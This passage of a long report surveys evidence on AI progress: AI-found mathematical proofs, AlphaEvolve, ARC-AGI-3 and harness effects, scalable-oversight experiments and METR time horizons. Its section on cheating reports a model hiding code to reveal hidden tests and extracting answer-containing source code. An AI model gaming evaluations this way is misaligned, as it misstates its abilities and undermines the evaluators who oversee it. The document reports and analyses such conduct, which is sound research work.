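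Alpöge chose the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no person fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

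These results go well beyond the mastery of known material that sceptics allowed for. AI systems have now found proofs that generations of mathematicians looked for and missed. It is still unclear whether AI can form basic new concepts, which is the question behind the abstraction barrier. A proof of 17 million lines might contain a powerful new idea or an extremely long combination of familiar ones, and mathematicians can't tell which until they understand it. The results are also hard to credit to any one training method, because OpenAI has not released its model and the Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents using a great deal of test-time compute.

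### AlphaEvolve: a generator paired with a checker

A checker can also guide a search without changing the model's parameters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, is an example. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and prompts Gemini language models to modify them. It runs the modified programs, saves the promising ones and repeats the cycle. It keeps a variety of programs because modifying the current best one may not lead to further improvement.

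AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and applying a method from 1969 twice needs 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for tables of this kind in 56 years, and the saving of one multiplication compounds when a program splits a large table into smaller ones. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

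AlphaEvolve also produced practical gains at Google, including a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The faster code is a small instance of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini helped speed up its own training.

The evaluator limits what this approach can do. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of bad ideas because each one wastes only the time it takes to run. But it can't start on a problem until someone has written code that scores the solutions, and for many problems writing that code is the hardest part.

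### Whether the gains carry over to work without a checker

Many of the most striking recent results in other fields also come from work that can be checked. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a 500,000-line program, was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux were found and patched. In both cases, a computer could run the resulting code to show whether it worked.

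Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a column in News India Times that AI has advanced most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. He expects much less progress in areas such as cancer research, where living systems can take years to respond to an experiment. Slow feedback is a good reason to expect slower training on such tasks, but a model might still apply skills it learned elsewhere. For example, it might learn from mathematics to consider alternatives and notice contradictions, then do the same with a legal brief.

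*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas. Among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, most that were good at mathematics showed little matching gain elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Its improvement carried over well to other areas when it was trained with reinforcement learning, but it often became worse in those areas when it learned by copying worked solutions. The training method may therefore matter more than the subject. But the tests in other areas also had calculable scores, so they provide little evidence about months-long work with no agreed answer.

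The 2025 Olympiad results are an intermediate case, because human experts can reliably grade a proof written in ordinary language but a simple program can't. The results suggest that training can work somewhat beyond automatically checkable answers, at least where experts agree on what a right answer is.

Developers can also try to make judgement easier to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a model using a list of criteria for each question, with a second model scoring answers against the list. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be whether the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance. This worked better on a medical benchmark than asking for a single overall rating. But the benchmark also uses lists of criteria, so the result doesn't establish that patients would get better care. An answer can also meet every criterion and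 still be bad advice if the list leaves something out.

### Grading answers that people can't judge

Lean is an unusual grader because its kernel can check proofs it could never have found, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI system proposed an economic policy that was better than any expert's, no comparable program could confirm it. Experts might reject the policy because they didn't understand it, or accept a worse one because it sounded convincing, and training on their ratings would then reward the system for being persuasive.

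Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an early version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). No superhuman model was available, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superhuman student. They trained a model at the level of GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

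share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It had already learned the tasks well in pretraining, and the supervisor's labels mostly showed it which task to do. When training also encouraged it to keep its confident answers where they differed from the labels, it recovered nearly 80%.

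The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, with the student usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. This task is the most like the open-ended judgement that superhuman work would require. The language results may also be too optimistic, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no text shows how a superintelligence would do its work.

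Later experiments tried to make the supervisor more capable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about a story they couldn't read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers and could quote from the text. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. These judges lacked information but could follow an argument once they saw the relevant passage, so debate might help much less when a person can't follow the argument.

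*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a weaker model succeeds in supervising a stronger one as the gap in ability widens. It used four games and rated the models on a scale like the one for chess. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would score about 91%, supervision succeeded in 51.7% of debates. It succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in a program. These were simplified games between models. People could improve their odds by supervising in stages, with each model checking one only slightly stronger than itself, but an error at any stage could then pass to all the later ones.

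## Tests of the abilities said to be missing: learning on the job and long-term memory

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves a model before its developers release it. People also keep learning while they work. A new accountant, for example, learns in her first months which clients pay late and how her manager likes reports laid out, without anyone preparing those lessons in advance. Several prominent researchers think present methods can't produce this kind of learning, however large the models become.

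### The arguments for a new method

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that less of what they learn carries over to new situations. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model fixes the second bug and brings back the first.

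Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expects that student to have a worse career than one who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Developers may add to the problem by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. Sutskever doubts that 100 times more scale would transform what models can do, so he expects a return to the open-ended research of the years before 2020, with much bigger computers.

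Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks models need a different way of representing the world. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he said before leaving Meta that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. He wants systems to learn a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. A person with a world model knows that a cup will fall if she pushes it off the table, even if she has never seen that cup.

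Patel's own objection is that models don't learn from experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he calls continual learning (learning that goes on after training) "a huge bottleneck". A model can tidy up a podcast transcript for him, but it doesn't gradually learn his preferences, so he still hires a person to do it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that AI companies train models in advance on skills such as making PowerPoint slides. He takes this as a sign that the companies expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. But a company might do the same even if it expected better learners soon, because it wants a product to sell now, and teaching a skill once may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

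Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. He called the remaining problems "tractable" but difficult, which leaves open the possibility that years of work on present methods could solve them.

### The reply from past progress

The usual reply is that models have already overcome limitations that seemed fundamental. One example is the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

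The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that in March 2026 pretrained models still did badly on the original puzzles if they answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning models did much better. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set of puzzles and 90.4% on a harder second set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

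Both sides can cite this history as support. As the critics would expect, larger pretrained models alone didn't solve the puzzles, but the solution kept the pretrained network and added reinforcement learning and test-time compute. That counts as incremental engineering if "incremental" means that the network remains the core of the system. Sutskever says the distinction between scaling and finding a better use for computing power is becoming less clear.

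Past success doesn't guarantee that the remaining gaps will close. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade. High scores on the older puzzles may also overstate how well models handle new problems. Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours while solving one puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The ARC Prize Foundation infers that the puzzles were well represented in Gemini 3's training data, and suspects that some models have practised on huge numbers of similar ones.

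### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

The third version of the test, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and realise several moves later that the level ends when the block covers a certain cell. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

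The games rely on ideas that people everywhere share, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and they contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Only 25 are public. The private ones are harder and use mostly different rules, so a developer can't prepare for them just by studying the public ones.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on a larger set of candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

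A score also depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

score = (the smaller of 1.15 and h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as this human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more in a game's total, which can't exceed 100%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved few levels, or that it solved them inefficiently.

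The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score became 0.50%, held by Claude Opus 4.6, after the foundation revised the scoring in April and changed the baseline from the second-best human player to the median. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup.

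### What the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% implies

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The second, the provider's adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores on the 55 semi-private games at different settings for how much it reasons.

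| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

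These results suggest that much of the apparent weakness at learning new games came from poor memory, which fairly ordinary software could fix. They also show why models need to be compared on the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

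It is less clear which of Astra's scores is the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But a human player remembers her own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions people had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. One such harness, which researchers at Duke University built around a few public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

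### Whether Astra learns new things as efficiently as people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after models could solve the games. This is strong evidence against the claim that current methods always need far more experience than people to learn something new, at least where the rules are fixed. Astra's best run was much more expensive, at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

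Astra may also have learned from practice on similar games. Developers had known the format for months, and such practice seems to have helped an earlier model, Opus 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator says this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what training Anthropic used. If Astra had similar training, it would resemble Sutskever's first student.

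Other games give some evidence of broader learning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the training data could have included a great deal about the first game.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. The scores also don't show whether models and people learn in the same way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) collected recordings of people thinking aloud as they played, which researchers can compare with records of models playing.

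### Long-term memory in the ten-ability profile

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes, and a model can pass it without remembering anything the next day. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scored GPT-5 at 57%, tests longer-lasting memory directly. It divides human cognition into ten abilities and gives each one up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
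|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The storage tests check, for example, whether a system can summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before, or format a balance sheet according to a standard it discussed earlier in the week. Neither model earned any points on these tests. Both earned some points for retrieval because they can quickly list ideas and words they learned in training, but they lost points for inventing facts.

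Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, scores rose a lot in mathematics and reasoning but not at all in long-term memory storage. This is the best evidence here for the critics' view, because more training appears not to have fixed the weakness. However, two models are a very short series. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed no others in August 2026, so its scores don't show whether newer systems have improved.

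The total also depends on giving every ability equal weight. A system that can't retain anything between sessions would lose only 10 points, but Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether it should count as generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with an average that drops sharply if any part is close to zero. For example, GPT-5's working memory was perfect for text but zero for sound, and its working-memory score falls from 43.8% with an ordinary average to 1.9% with this one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that even a system with a total of 90% would be badly impaired if it had no long-term storage.

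### How much data people and models need

Sutskever also argues that people learn from far less data than models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 10,000 times as many, and later models often train on much more. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

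Self-driving cars have also had far more practice than human learners. Transformer's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida, which would be 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far, as well as billions of simulated miles.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. A child also learns from seeing and touching things, trying out actions and being corrected, which a word count leaves out. The learner driver had spent years watching how objects and people move before her first drive. Waymo's total includes ordinary trips with passengers, so the cars may not have needed all those miles to learn. And the language model learned about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, far more than the child did.

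People also start with traits that evolved. Babies only minutes old prefer looking at face-like patterns. Sutskever suggests that emotions may be another inherited advantage, and describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, a part of some AI systems that estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a model graded only on the final result gets no feedback until the game ends. Better value functions would make training faster, but Sutskever thinks models could learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

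The comparison also confuses two kinds of learning. A model needs an enormous amount of data to set its parameters during training. Once trained, it can learn a new game from its context, the text and images it is working with at that moment. Astra did this with fewer actions than most people who completed the same levels. Pretraining is inefficient, as the critics say, but a model can still learn quickly afterwards. The inefficiency matters most in fields that lack large amounts of data.

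### Attempts at continual learning

Sutskever regards continual learning as central to superintelligence. In a passage of the interview that *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes, he says that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little at first but is eager to learn. Such a system would do poorly on a general knowledge test on its first day but might outdo every expert a few years later.

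The simplest way to give a model a memory is to keep everything in its context. Programmers already do this when they load all of a project's code into a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a workaround that hides the model's lack of long-term memory. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for jobs that build on days or weeks of experience. Summaries let the model work for longer within its context, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but a summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it.

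A model can also save what it learns outside itself. In one ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. This is a form of learning, because the later programs built on the earlier ones. But Astra made separate tools for each game, so the test didn't show skill building up from one job to the next, as the accountant's does.

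Changing a model's parameters would be closer to how people learn. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attaching a small set of extra parameters to a model and adjusting them continually as it gains experience. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can damage old skills. Developers would also have to keep testing the model because it would keep changing. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to have its model learn while people use it.

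The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from models whose parameters stayed fixed during play. These gains are good evidence that engineering can extend a model's memory within a task, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could become an expert at a job by doing it for a year. If models can't do that, Patel's objection would still hold for much office work, even if they could learn any short game.

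### Attempts at world models

LeCun's alternative is a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA system converts a scene into a compressed description and predicts how that description will change, whereas a video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame. It can therefore predict that a cup will fall without predicting the pattern of light on the glaze. In LeCun's wider plan, a second system would act, learn from the consequences and use this world model to try out actions before taking them.

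Meta's V-JEPA 2 has shown that part of this works. A robot using it moved particular objects on command, though it hadn't seen them before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build more general models that predict the effects of actions. Google DeepMind also announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world, and companies already use world models to make realistic images and train self-driving cars.

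Language models may be acquiring some of the same ability without a new design. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules, recording where objects were and what each action would do to them, and used those rules to plan its moves. This counts against the strongest version of LeCun's view, that a language model could never form a useful model of an unfamiliar world. But the games are played on a grid with 16 colours, which is far simpler than a kitchen, where a robot must cope with liquids, soft materials and things it can't see.

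Supporters of world models hope that a better grasp of cause and effect would also help with long projects outside the physical world, such as launching a product in a new market. Language models are getting better at breaking such goals into steps, but they are often unreliable when there are many steps. Transformer reports that planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, so it is still a conjecture that they would do better on long projects.

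## Comparisons with people on the same work: task length and judgement

Critics expect current models to struggle with long projects. Researchers can test this by giving models and people the same tasks and measuring how success depends on a task's length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this mainly with software tasks. Its chart of the results is among the most widely shared evidence that AI is improving quickly.

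### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task's length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours.

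METR then runs the model six times on every task, using software that lets it work through many steps with tools. After reviewers have looked for runs in which the model cheated, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the curve gives a 20% chance of success on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so the 80% time horizon is one hour.

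The two horizons differ by a similar amount in practice. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an 80% horizon of about four hours.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

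Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown since GPT-4.

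| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
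| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | different set of tasks |

The first five rows come from a January release in which METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the entries for 2025 are probably a little high. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

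METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. The January release showed faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 days with the newer, larger set. The larger set lowered the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which multiplied the measured progress between the two models by 2.4. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

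On 20 November 2026, METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

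The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one scale, gives a similar rate. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it, and Naam describes a rule of thumb that every five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that pace, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Naam also reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Neither figure is an independent check, because both come from converting a capability score into a time horizon using METR's earlier measurements.

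### What the trend predicts

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. A 40-hour horizon must grow 50-fold to reach a year, which takes 5.64 doublings. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, it will need two more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a year. The table counts from Astra's release in September 2026.

| Doubling time | 50% success on year-long tasks | 80% success on year-long tasks |
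|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months (May 2028) | 28 months (end of 2028) |
| 7 months | 40 months (end of 2029) | 54 months (early 2031) |

A model with a one-year horizon would finish about half of the software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year. That wouldn't make it an AGI, because the tasks used to measure the horizon cover only a few technical fields. But such a model would matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, since much of AI research is software work.

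The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and it saw no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and no one can tell from the early data where it will level off. Small changes in those data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

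### Too few long tasks

There is the least evidence for long tasks, which the extrapolation depends on. In METR's January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

Timing people on much longer tasks would be expensive and slow. At $100 an hour, paying three people to attempt a single year-long task would cost $600,000 and take a year. By then, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown tenfold.

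METR also needs tasks that a model fails. If a model succeeds on nearly everything, the curve doesn't clearly show where success drops to 50%, and small changes in the results can greatly change the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why the interval for its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range equals about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In April 2026, Lee concluded that the latest acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

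The human times are uncertain too, even those METR measured. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that METR's method leaves out people who tried a task and failed. If two out of five people finish a task, its length depends only on those two, who are probably better than the rest. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

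These errors have a small effect on the forecast. A 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, which would move a 20-month forecast by at most two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people on harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

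### When a model cheats

Models can also pass a task by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs.

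| Scoring of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This may underestimate Sol, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes overestimates it, since finding the answer key is a different skill from solving the problem. Leaving the runs out leaves too little data to determine the curve, because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative.

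The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress, which is most of the time needed to go from week-long to year-long tasks under the fast extrapolation. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmarks that Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

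### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Some critics think METR's chart would be uninformative even if its measurements were perfect. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small group of people who resemble its own researchers.

METR has acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score the answers, so few tasks require a choice between competing values. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few limit the resources a worker can use, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. A model that writes a faulty program can usually test it and try again, whereas a mistake in real work, such as sending a customer the wrong price list, may lose the contract.

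Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that people rely on, and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That seems reasonable but is an assumption, and many jobs need the higher success rates.

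Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than from larger models. If so, the gains are weak evidence that scaling alone is enough, but they still support incremental engineering, since the developers added these tools to the same kind of network.

Task times also depend on how much the worker already knows. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced employee may be much faster, by up to ten times according to Naam. A 40-hour horizon might therefore correspond to a few hours of an expert's work on her own project.

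METR's experiments support part of the criticism. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also do much worse on AI companies' real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

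Witkin's conclusion still goes too far. A jump from minutes to many hours on one set of tasks is strong evidence that models have become much better at long, well-defined software work. Messiness may reduce a model's horizon by a factor of ten or more, but if horizons on messy work double at the same rate, growth would make up for a tenfold reduction in 12 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether horizons on messy work do grow at the same rate, which the chart doesn't show.

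### Tests of judgement

METR's November update also tested models on work that a program can't score. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a model might cheat. METR's researchers judged the designs. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments. They did this worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

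Press accounts of the first test differ on whether any model cleared the bar. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being worth using. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. The accounts agree that models are still much weaker at this kind of work than at coding.

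If the rating did rise from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, the improvement matters more than the current level. Training on checkable tasks can't directly reward good evaluation design, so a large gain within a year would suggest that some skill carries over from checkable work, or that developers have found other ways to train judgement. Either would be evidence that incremental engineering can improve AI in areas beyond mathematics and code.

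The evidence is still too coarse to predict future progress. Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from a scale with a few verbal grades, and they can disagree about the same design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said understanding these abilities would take much more work.

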